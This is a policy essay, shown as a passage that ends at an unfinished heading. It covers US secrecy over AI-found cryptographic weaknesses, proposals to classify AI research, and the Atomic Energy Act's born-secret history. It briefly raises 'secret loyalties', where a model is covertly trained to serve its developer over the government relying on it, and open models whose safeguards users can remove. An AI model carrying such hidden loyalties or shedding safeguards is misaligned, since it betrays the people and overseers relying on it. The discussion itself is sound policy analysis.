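People online speculated about the missing details. Some claimed that RSA was broken, or that banks had only days left. Others believed that AI had nearly solved P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The question has large implications for encryption. Bitcoin, whose security depends on cryptography, fell below $52,000, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. An unnamed US official eventually told Axios that people did not need to hoard food.

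The warning achieved its main purpose. Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said it would finish by 2027. The government got this response without revealing anything an attacker could use. But it could have avoided much of the confusion. The sentence distinguishing the secret findings from the lattice papers was safe to publish on December 5 and would almost certainly have been just as safe on December 2.

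### The restrictions under consideration

The next day Reuters reported that the NSA had shared proposed rules with AI companies. The rules would include security clearances for sensitive work, a first look for the NSA at significant results, and limits on the ability of commercial AI users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. It was unclear how widely the rules would apply or whether they would be binding. A requirement for clearances would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, according to the Reuters story in Geo News. In that decade the government tried and ultimately failed to control the use and export of many strong encryption programs.

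No existing statute clearly lets the NSA require clearances for, or a first look at, research that a company funds itself. Ordinary classification does not cover such research, and the statutory category of Restricted Data covers only nuclear information. Executive Order 14409 invites companies to submit models for testing but does not require them to report what those models discover. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the government can silence people who apply for patents, as it did with cryptographers in 1978, but a company can avoid that law by not applying. An order forbidding publication would also be a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional.

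The government could still achieve much of this in other ways. If the NSA paid for the small research team it reportedly wants, it could classify the results and require clearances in the contract. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, could keep listed technical knowledge from foreign staff and customers. But they would not let the NSA see results first or prevent American employees from doing the research. The companies could also agree to the rules, as many academic cryptographers did in the 1980s when they voluntarily submitted their papers for review.

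Limits on commercial users are the easiest to impose, because a company can decide what its product will help with. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they were already strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But security engineers and attackers often ask the same questions, so a strict filter could prevent a bank from testing its own encryption while attackers turned to an open model without the filter.

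Clearances would be more disruptive because the companies employ foreign experts around the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve the work for Americans. Both of Reuters' sources said that AI researchers and cryptographers had already voiced frustration at the pause.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems comfortable with government control in this field. He said on a podcast broadcast on December 6 that encryption was a "special case" and that the government was right to decide that it should determine "who sees what when". The joint statement OpenAI had issued the day before was less favourable to restrictions. It noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and cited an argument against slowing that research down.

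### Delay and Goldwasser's objection

Encryption takes years to replace. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the federal deadline for adopting post-quantum standards from 2035 to 2030, and some old equipment cannot be updated at all. If a company published a practical attack now, criminals and foreign intelligence services could use it long before most organisations had protected themselves. They could also read messages they had stored years earlier, which no later upgrade can protect. Defenders would gain relatively little from seeing the attack, because they can move to the new standards without knowing exactly how their old encryption fails.

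This justifies keeping a discovery quiet, but the NSA also asked companies to stop making discoveries. The best argument for that request is that spies can't steal an attack nobody has found. Once a company finds one, it has to protect it, and intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and build on it. The companies are responsible for their own security, and governments have little ability to check it.

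MIT professor Shafi Goldwasser accepts the case for careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, particularly when people need time to repair systems. But she thinks that mathematical discoveries cannot be confined to one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making them. She also argues that decades of open research and attempted attacks have made cryptography strong. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

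The companies cited her in their joint statement, and their own experience supports her. Two laboratories separately found weaknesses in the same year, which suggests that a third could do so without stealing anything. Some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones, and a Reuters source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If Chinese researchers are working on the same problems, a pause of that length could use up most of the American lead. Soghoian, the security expert who doubted that anyone could monopolise mathematics, also expects foreign companies to continue research that Americans are not allowed to do.

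Her argument is weaker against a short pause. A few months without a stolen attack would help organisations that can change their encryption quickly, even if an adversary eventually finds the weakness on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own changes by the middle of 2027. But many organisations will need until 2030 or later, and a pause by three American companies seems unlikely to protect them for that long.

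The value of a pause also depends on which research it covers. Pausing work on older systems would give up little, because everyone has already been advised to replace them, but pausing work on the post-quantum standards would be a mistake. Hundreds of organisations are about to depend on these standards for decades, and a weakness found in 2027 would be far easier to fix than one found in 2035. HAWK's designers could withdraw it in a day because Anthropic found the flaw before anyone used the scheme. The reports do not make clear whether the NSA's request distinguishes between old and new systems, but one of Reuters' sources said the leading American companies were at a virtual standstill.

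## Proposals to classify AI research itself

The NSA's requests to companies concerned one use of AI, codebreaking. Some writers want secrecy to also cover the methods for building AI models, with two different aims. One is to keep a national lead, so that American researchers can keep using the best methods while China cannot. The other is to stop certain methods from spreading at all, because terrorists could misuse the resulting systems or nobody could control them.

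Two aims of secrecy, protecting a lead in AI and keeping dangerous methods from terrorists, can conflict. Secrecy that protects a lead is worth having even if it lasts only a year, but secrecy meant to keep a method from terrorists fails with the first serious leak. A government that wanted a lead would pool the companies' methods and speed up research, while one that feared the methods would want fewer people to use them, including Americans.

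### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for protecting a lead. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental work. In one essay, *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that China could easily steal American companies' key methods, and that keeping them secret could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. He wrote that American export controls on chips had perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese companies, while American companies were leaking methods worth just as much.

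He thought the secrets could be protected, because probably only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough. The company could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them. He expected that companies would need the government's help against a determined Chinese effort, and that researchers would work in rooms built for classified material and accept limits on their freedom to leave.

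In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but also called it the only sane option. In a footnote, he noted that neither Congress nor the vice president had known about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

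In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission asked for money and priority in procurement, but did not propose new secrecy rules.

In 2025, Mark and Scher proposed a scheme in which Congress would empower agencies to classify kinds of AI research, including private research. Scientists could publish only what the government had declassified. Mark and Scher present classification as a way to keep methods from malicious actors and American intellectual property from rivals. They call it a sound policy but do not say it should come before other measures.

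Congress has not created the programme the commission wanted, and the leading companies remain separate and private. Energy Secretary Chris Wright did call the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Aschenbrenner went on to run a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The date he predicted for a government project has not yet arrived, but he was right that the security agencies would become closely involved.

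He also expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. If the gap is now only about 90 days, Chinese companies may have stolen American methods, as he feared, or found good methods themselves. Public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

### Secrecy and openness in 2026

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed recent study of the problem. It describes five levels of protection for AI methods and what each would cost, but does not take a position on what should be secret. The lower levels resemble good practice in any careful company. The top two could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, and companies might not be able to implement them without the government.

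The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes nearly the opposite of classification. Its *AI 2040* plan, published in July, would delay superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) until 2040. Governments would restrict what companies may do with very large computing clusters but make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies could catch up. The group had earlier predicted that the AI race would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's main elements.

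People who fear uncontrolled AI disagree about whether secrecy helps. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that nobody can reverse total openness, so an uncertain government should choose a policy it can change. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a staff member at the AI evaluation group METR, is sympathetic to the plan but concedes that it would wipe out much of the companies' intellectual property and give up a large part of the American lead.

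Official policy in 2026 has not gone as far as classifying general research methods. The proposed clearance rules for cryptography come closest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills and drafts in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a broader strategy for superintelligence proposed by RAND, under which the government would develop tools to understand the most advanced AI at home and abroad. Officials would then need to know how fast AI research was moving, whether or not they told the public.

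### A company that doubles its research speed

Suppose an American company lets AI agents design and run many of its experiments, then measures its research speed and finds that it has doubled.

RAND's figures illustrate the size of this change. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same computing power goes almost three times as far after a year, and it would go eight times as far if the halving took four months. This is simplified because experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and the company might run short of chips before it got the full benefit.

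The speed-up figure alone would do little for a rival beyond alarming its government. It would show that such a speed-up was possible, which might help the rival's researchers get funding for a similar effort. But a capable rival can make the same measurement with its own staff and would probably find something similar before long. A detailed breakdown would reveal more. For example, if the company reported that most of the gain came from agents choosing better experiments, a rival would know which skill to work on.

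A training method, such as a recipe that makes agents good at choosing experiments, is much more valuable to steal than one model's weights, because the thief can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage".

If two companies start level and one has a secret recipe that doubles its research speed, in a year it does work that would have taken two years at the old pace, while its rival does one year's work. If the rival steals the recipe after three months, it is behind by only three months of work at the old pace, and at the new speed it can do that much work in six weeks. Any thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to use the recipe. A large state could supply these, but a small terrorist group probably could not, though it might sell the recipe to someone who could.

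Stealing the agents themselves would be faster still. Aschenbrenner worried most about China copying the weights of an automated AI researcher and immediately using it to develop a successor.

#### What the public would lose

If the government classified the number, federal regulators with clearances could still see it, but most state regulators could not. Even the federal regulators would have trouble using it in public. Mark and Scher estimate that an agency can need more than 200 days to get approval for a new form that collects information from companies. In that time, the company in the example would do work that would have taken it more than thirteen months at its old pace. This is a strong argument for giving regulators faster procedures, but regulators could not make it openly if the number were secret.

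Voters would lose more, because they would have no other way to learn it. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress called for a joint committee of both houses of Congress on automated AI research because it considers the danger urgent. A measured doubling would be some of the best evidence for or against that claim. Safety researchers outside the company would also lose a guide to how long they have to learn to control the next generation of models.

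Classifying the recipe would affect safety researchers most, because they could not examine how the company had trained the agents. *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the example of secret loyalties, where a company could train a model to serve the company's interests even when a government or army was relying on it. Openness about training would make this much harder.

Strict security would also hinder researchers inside the company. *Implications of the AI security gap* explains that much safety work consists of trying things on the strongest available model and watching how it responds. Fewer people could do this, and they would have to wait for approval for many of their experiments.

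Few voters could assess a training recipe themselves, but they depend on experts who can. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares several policies by how well the public could discuss safety cases, which are developers' arguments that their systems are safe. If developers published all their research, the discussion would be very well informed. If governments let them publish with redactions, the quality of the discussion would depend on what was removed. Under strict secrecy for algorithms, the public could not have an informed discussion.

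Regulators and outside auditors could send cleared inspectors to look at the recipe. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. Classification would limit developers to auditors who already had clearances or could wait for them.

Aschenbrenner replies that secrecy makes AI safer because it gives the leading country more time. A country with a lead of one or two years can delay a training run when its safety tests look bad and still stay ahead, whereas one with a lead of only one or two months will feel that it has to keep going. He accepts that strict security might slow American research by perhaps a tenth, but thinks that is far better than having rivals steal all of it.

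This is a good argument for protecting the recipe, but a lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of it for safety work, and outsiders could not check whether it did. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes some protections inside a government project, including formal ways to dissent, stronger whistleblower rights and mandatory reports when a model shows worrying abilities. These would help staff warn their superiors, but the government would still be judging its own project.

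Aschenbrenner's argument does not justify classifying the number, because the company can announce that its research has doubled in speed without revealing the recipe.

### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

Writers have compared AI to at least fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Gibbons finds that the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one, and supporters of classification rely on it.

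#### Private ownership

The wartime government paid for the bomb and owned the results, but private companies own the most advanced AI methods. Gibbons compares the power of their chief executives to the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because in both cases one person makes a decision that could harm millions.

Aschenbrenner sees that concentration of power as a reason for government control. He expects the companies to become defence contractors, like Boeing, which builds bombers. He admits that this arrangement would be unusually private for such a dangerous technology, since no company may possess a complete nuclear weapon. Private ownership makes secrecy harder, because the government would have to pay the companies or compel them, but officials can still classify work done under a government contract.

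#### Broad use

Unlike a nuclear bomb, which has one use and one legal customer, AI has thousands of uses. The defence think tank NIPP (2026) says that treating AI as a class of weapons is a category error, and that countries are competing for chips, factories and talent. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also rejects nuclear policy as a model for a general-purpose technology.

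*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that if AI is an ingredient in many products, the government can keep a particular military system secret without controlling the whole AI industry, as it already does with most military technology.

Aschenbrenner answers that nuclear technology had civilian uses too. Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used what it had learned to build airliners, and he expects civilian uses of superintelligence to flourish once the most dangerous period has passed. But unlike the airlines, which were waiting for a new product, businesses already depend on AI. Such broad use is a strong objection to classifying the models themselves, but a weaker one to classifying a training recipe, because customers can use a model without knowing how the company trained it. Classifying a recipe would hurt people who train their own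 models, such as a hospital laboratory that could use the same recipe to improve medical reasoning.

#### How easily the knowledge spreads

Some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough to pass on in conversation. Experts who advised RAND said the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways a method could leak. Their experts considered exploiting human weaknesses, such as careless conversation, highly feasible for every kind of adversary, from the least capable to the strongest states. Mark and Scher add that the internet makes secrecy harder to enforce, citing Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member whose leaks of secret military documents circulated in Discord chat rooms in 2023.

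Defenders of classifying AI research can cite trading firms as evidence that private companies can keep short secrets. People in the business told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. But foreign intelligence services have less reason to steal a trading strategy than a route to superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies would need government help to resist them.

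Rivals can also discover a method independently, which vetting cannot prevent. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) separates technological secrets, such as algorithms, which others can discover this way, from social secrets, such as a government's plans. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some AI methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years. This uncertainty matters less to a government that wants a temporary lead than to one that wants to permanently stop a method from spreading.

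#### Physical bottlenecks

Someone who knows how a nuclear bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build one, and both are hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. Mark and Scher accept that the physical barriers to AI are much lower. Those barriers are still substantial at the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one of its models, and RAND credits the company's success partly to better algorithms. But analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

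The American government does not fully control this bottleneck either. Factories in Taiwan make and package most advanced AI chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project using the existing supply chain could install Chinese sabotage devices in its own data centres. Moving production to the United States would take years.

The physical barrier also shrinks as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, it falls to a tenth in a little over two years. If research moved twice as fast, the same drop would take about thirteen months. A small company, and eventually perhaps a criminal group, might later be able to train a model that only a giant data centre can train today.

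Arguably the strongest argument for secrecy is that limits on chips become less effective as each chip can do more, so a government that wants to stop the spread of dangerous AI may have to control the methods as well. But other countries would have to keep the same secrets, because an American law could not stop a laboratory in Beijing or Paris from publishing the methods.

#### Defining the secret

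Congress could define nuclear secrets by reference to weapons and the materials in them, but AI has no such obvious boundary. RAND defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique or piece of know-how that materially improves an AI system. That definition works well in a security guide, but as a legal definition it would cover a large share of the field's ordinary research, from a new way of writing prompts to a new design for an entire model.

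A narrower definition might miss the discoveries that matter most. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that was mainly about machine translation. An official looking for dangerous research would almost certainly have allowed its publication. Congress could instead classify any method that cut the cost of training by, say, a factor of ten, but researchers often learn how much a method saves only after many people have tried it.

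Mark and Scher advise against blanket bans and would limit classification to research that poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, partly because the courts would probably require that limit. This standard might cover a method for making a model that designs biological weapons, but it would be much harder to apply to a general training recipe whose main effect was to put American companies six months further ahead. The definition most likely to survive in court is therefore better suited to stopping the spread of dangerous methods than to protecting a lead.

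Aschenbrenner's proposed project would avoid much of the problem of defining dangerous AI research. If the best researchers worked for the government at a secure site, officials could classify everything they did there. However, a university group that found the same method with its own money could still publish it.

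## The Atomic Energy Act and information that is secret from birth

A university group that designed a new nuclear weapon with its own money could not legally publish the design. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, the design would be secret from the moment the group worked it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified", and no other American law makes information secret this way.

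### The physicists' silence

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any official asked them to. In February 1939, soon after German chemists showed that uranium atoms could split, the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard urged colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their papers. He feared Nazi Germany would build a bomb. Quist recounts that journal editors agreed to accept papers but delay printing them, so that authors would keep the credit. But Szilard could not reach an agreement with the leading French group, some Americans saw no need for secrecy, and the plan failed that year.

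The review system physicists set up in June 1940 worked better, but it came too late for some papers. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper on making plutonium in a reactor. Shortly afterwards, a physics journal printed a Berkeley paper on neptunium that contained a clue to the same idea. British scientists were so irritated that their embassy protested. A Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped covering the atomic nucleus, and correctly guessed why.

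Secrecy slowed the Americans too. Quist thinks the physicist who ran the review system, Gregory Breit, and the head of the government's uranium committee, Lyman Briggs, probably delayed the bomb significantly by sharing too little. Briggs failed to circulate a draft British report finding that a bomb was feasible. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that the strict separation of research teams had kept Americans from realising in 1940 that they could make enough light uranium for a bomb. British scientists, who could discuss their work with each other, worked it out and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard believed that without this separation the United States could have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. The Americans did lose months, though Szilard was a critic of the rules and was guessing about how much sooner the bombs could have been ready.

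### What Congress made secret

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the 1946 Act would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". One witness warned that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Then, early in 1946, news broke of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada, and members of Congress worried that the Espionage Act was too weak. The final Act covered nearly all information about atomic energy and called this information Restricted Data.

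The current definition of Restricted Data, which dates from 1954, covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes anything the government has declassified or moved to another category. Read literally, the provision on energy covers how every nuclear power station works, so the civilian industry depends on information the government has chosen to release.

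In 1954 Congress wanted private companies to build those power stations. Until then, companies had generally seen Restricted Data only for defence work. The new Act barely changed the definition of Restricted Data, but it made information easier to declassify and added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing it. It also created a limited clearance for less sensitive material. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, began to issue permits that let businesses use Restricted Data for civilian purposes.

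### Release, access and penalties

The Department of Energy now holds the commission's powers over secrecy. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, which contains the Act, the department must keep Restricted Data under continuous review and declassify whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 test was stricter, because the commission could release information only if publication would not harm security at all.

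Some information leaves the Restricted Data category without becoming public. The Energy and Defense departments can jointly move data on the military use of nuclear weapons into a class called Formerly Restricted Data. This data is still secret, but soldiers can read it with an ordinary military clearance. A similar transfer lets intelligence agencies handle information about foreign nuclear programmes.

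For decades, Quist explains, officials could not reclassify Restricted Data once they had declassified it. Congress came to regret this, and in 1981 it let the Department of Energy control some sensitive nuclear information that was no longer classified. A later amendment lets the Departments of Energy and Defense return weapon designs from the military class, Formerly Restricted Data, to Restricted Data.

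The U.S. Code requires contractors and licensees to promise in writing to keep Restricted Data from any individual until the government has investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and found that giving them access will not endanger security. The Act forbids sharing Restricted Data with other countries, except under special agreements.

The heaviest penalty, life in prison, applies to anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Someone who communicates it with only "reason to believe" it will be used that way faces up to ten years. Neither offence requires the person to have stolen anything or signed a secrecy agreement. The government can also ask a court to stop anyone about to break the law. It did so in 1979 to keep a monthly magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how hydrogen bombs work.

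### How the Act reverses the usual rule

The Atomic Energy Act makes an idea it covers secret even if no official has ever heard of it, whereas the ordinary rules would leave that idea open. The idea stays secret indefinitely unless an official decides to release it.

Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a citizen who scribbles their own weapon design on a napkin, which the government could then in theory claim a right to seize. The Act forbids people to pass on such an idea, but not to have it. Quist notes that inventors without a clearance might not be allowed to keep their own work.

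In 1946 the doctrine was less radical than it sounds, because it mostly confirmed existing secrecy. The government owned essentially all the country's fissile material, and almost all atomic research took place inside its own secret programme. The doctrine became important for outsiders only when private researchers entered the field.

### Private researchers under the Act

At first the commission relied on requests. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and all four complied. The NSA's requests to AI companies in 2026 follow the same pattern, except that a criminal statute backed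 the commission's requests.

#### KMS Fusion

The best-documented case began in the late 1960s, when the physicist Keith Brueckner calculated that lasers could compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fused and released energy. He had consulted for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and knew that hydrogen bombs also work by compressing their fuel. In 1969 the commission's security staff told him his work was classified and he must stop. He and KMS, the Michigan company backing him, appealed to the commissioners, who let the research continue as a classified private project.

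*Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) records the physicist's memories of these events. Brueckner thought the commission had been strict but fair, and had delayed him by only a few months. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, noted that letters from the time give a less friendly impression.

The government both regulated KMS and competed with it. Ray Kidder, who worked on laser fusion at the government's Livermore laboratory, recalls in *Laser Fusion* that the laboratory had been pursuing it in secret since 1962. In 1972 Livermore scientists published the case for compressing the fuel, while classification still prevented Brueckner from making some of the same points. A Los Alamos physicist accused him of stealing the laboratories' ideas. Because the earlier work was secret, Brueckner could not easily refute the charge, and in 2008 he still did not know what the laboratories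 had done before him. The government took eleven years to grant one of the fuel-pellet patents he had filed for in 1970.

Secrecy did not cause the company's failure. In 1974 KMS announced that it had produced neutrons from fusion, and it promised electricity for the grid within ten years. *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy* (Mehlhorn, 2024) reports that the company's data fell far short of its simulations. Brueckner's early estimate of the laser energy needed was too low by a factor of a thousand. Livermore's leaders, who could read all the secret research, were also far too optimistic, having predicted that fusion would break even by 1973.

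But secrecy did make such claims harder for outsiders to check. Livermore's scientists reported their progress in general terms while important experiments and models stayed classified. Researchers in Japan and Germany got their first detailed look only after the Department of Energy decided in December 1993 to release parts of this work, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

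#### SILEX

The government does not apply the born-secret doctrine strictly to most new methods of separating isotopes, including those for enriching uranium. Researchers may work openly until a method shows a reasonable potential to produce useful quantities of nuclear material, at which point, according to Quist, the information becomes classified. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission instructed anyone who demonstrated a new separation process to report it and receive guidance on classification.

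The Australian company Silex Systems began developing a laser method called SILEX in 1992, and an American company, USEC, bought rights to it in 1996. In June 2001 the US Energy Secretary classified parts of it as Restricted Data. The Federal Register notice (2001) was the first under a 1998 rule that requires the secretary or deputy secretary to make such decisions about private information personally and in writing, and to tell the public. In practice, this brings the treatment of private research much closer to ordinary classification.

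The owners did not object. Australia also classified the technology, and the companies continued to develop it under security controls. Although the details remained secret, arms control groups feared that the technology would help weapons spread. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed a SILEX enrichment plant in North Carolina over their protests.

#### How often the government used the power

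Officials rarely classified private research. When Secrecy News asked former and serving heads of the Energy Department's classification office, they recalled only two cases besides SILEX: KMS Fusion and another laser method for separating isotopes. The office had a long history of approaching private researchers whose work it wanted to review. The small number of cases may show restraint, but it would not include researchers who complied with a request or avoided the subject.

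### What the secrecy achieved

Mark and Scher cautiously suggest that born secrecy under the Act may have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They note that only nine countries have them and that there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group acquiring one.

It is hard to say how much the Act's secrecy slowed other countries. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told senators in 1945 that the hardest task had been obtaining the uranium or plutonium, not building the bomb. The difficulty of obtaining these materials may have slowed other countries more than secrecy did. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years after the Act, partly because its spies had already copied the wartime secrets.

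The best evidence that secrecy helped comes from 1955 to 1978, when officials declassified a large amount of nuclear information to promote civilian power and gain influence over foreign programmes. Quist concludes that some of it helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected, and India's 1974 nuclear test added to this worry. But the United States was also helping friendly countries build reactors, so nobody can neatly separate the effect of the information from that of the equipment.

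Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the commission in the 1960s, thought secrecy could only delay other countries. "Science cannot for long be kept under lock and key," he said in 1965. If the United States refused to help, he argued, other suppliers might offer nuclear technology without demanding that buyers use it peacefully. His point about secrecy applies better to basic physics, which any good scientist can rediscover, than to enrichment machinery, which takes years of engineering to perfect. Secrecy probably delayed other countries longer in building the machinery than in learning the physics.

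The harm from secrecy grew with time. In 1950 the American Institute of Physics published a declassification committee's view that close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. Secrecy also hid the record of its own effects. Scienceline (2015) reports that Wellerstein had to use freedom of information requests and recently declassified files to reconstruct the history of laser fusion decades after the events.

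### Whether the Act already covers AI models

An AI model that can help design a nuclear weapon may fall under the existing Act. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that if a model gives a user instructions for a bomb, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data. This could be true even if the model learned everything from public sources. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that a writer could reveal a secret by combining public facts in a new way, and a judge accepted this argument and temporarily blocked the article.

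Zhang and Henderson, researchers at Princeton, distinguish between open and closed models. If a company publishes a model's weights and users can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves might be secret from the moment training put the information there. If the company keeps the weights private and filters what users see, perhaps only the forbidden outputs would be secret. An open model is the more serious case because users can remove its safeguards and the company cannot recall it.

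The distinction makes practical sense, but the statute supports it only partly. The criminal provisions cover any information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. A closed model's weights could contain a bomb design even if a perfect filter stopped every user from seeing it, and the company might still be breaking the law by letting engineers without clearances copy the weights. Nobody knows how to find the few numbers among billions that hold the design, so the government might have to treat the whole model as secret.

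#### What a developer would have to know

A prosecutor would also have to prove intent or "reason to believe" that the data would cause harm. Zhang and Henderson think a company's own warnings could be used against it, and cite Anthropic's 2024 statement that its models were moving closer to posing nuclear and other serious risks. If so, a company that tests its models carefully and publishes the results takes on more legal risk than one that does not test them. A general warning is weak evidence that anyone expected a particular answer to help an enemy, but it could still make a company's lawyers wary of publishing.

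A developer without access to Restricted Data cannot reliably tell whether a model has reproduced textbook material or a secret. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and give developers a regular way to have their models checked. The largest companies can probably arrange such checks through private contacts, but small ones can't. Zhang and Henderson also want officials to test AI systems that do scientific research on their own, since such a system might work out a weapon secret that its developer never intended it to find.

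They doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. Controls on uranium and plutonium would still work even after a secret got out.

#### State laws

If the Act applies to AI, it might override some state laws. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass deaths with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law may already cover the nuclear part of this area so fully that states cannot regulate it, partly because the Act has no clause preserving state laws.

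That conclusion is open to doubt. Under the U.S. Code, the Act's criminal provisions "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws", and Quist quotes a similar clause on the control of information. A court might decide that "other laws" means only federal ones, but it might also decide that a state that makes companies pay for a disaster is not regulating nuclear secrets. Even if the states lost, the Act would not affect their rules on chemical and biological weapons, because it covers only nuclear information.

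### What a statute for AI research would have to define

For the same reason, the Act cannot make most AI research secret, however dangerous it is. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to legislate, because recent Supreme Court rulings require agencies to have explicit permission from Congress for decisions with such high economic and political stakes. They think the Defense Production Act, which presidents use to secure supplies for national defence, is a poor substitute because it is meant to increase supplies, not restrict publication.

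Congress would first have to define which AI information the law covers. The words "all data concerning" worked fairly well for nuclear research because the government already held nearly all the data, but much AI research is already public. The Congressional Research Service (1980) offered Congress narrower definitions of Restricted Data that would have excluded information already in the public domain. The 1954 wording is still in force, but an AI statute could include that exclusion from the start.

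The statute would also have to specify when secrecy begins. If AI methods were secret from birth, researchers could break the law before they understood what they had found. The approach to isotope separation is more workable, because research would stay open until a method passed a published threshold and its inventors had to report it. But a laser process takes years to develop, while an AI researcher might test an idea in an afternoon and describe it to colleagues the same day. A threshold would therefore work best for methods whose value can be shown only on very large computing clusters, because few people could cross it by accident.

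An AI secrecy law would also have to specify who may use the secrets. The 1955 permits gave companies access to Restricted Data for civilian business, and developers, outside safety researchers and foreign staff would need something similar. Congress would have to choose the test for releasing information and decide whether secrecy ends automatically. If secrecy lasted indefinitely, as it does under the Atomic Energy Act, many methods would stay secret long after they had stopped being useful to a rival.

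The KMS case also suggests that officials who classify a private discovery should not work for a laboratory that competes with the discoverer, and that they should keep a dated record of what the government already knew. Without such a record, an AI company whose method the government classified could not later show that it found the method first.

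## The Progressive case and the constitutional limits on secrecy

Only one American court has ruled directly on whether the government can use the born-secret doctrine to stop a publication. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, before a higher court could review the decision. Any attempt to classify privately funded AI research would raise the same First Amendment questions.

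### How Morland worked

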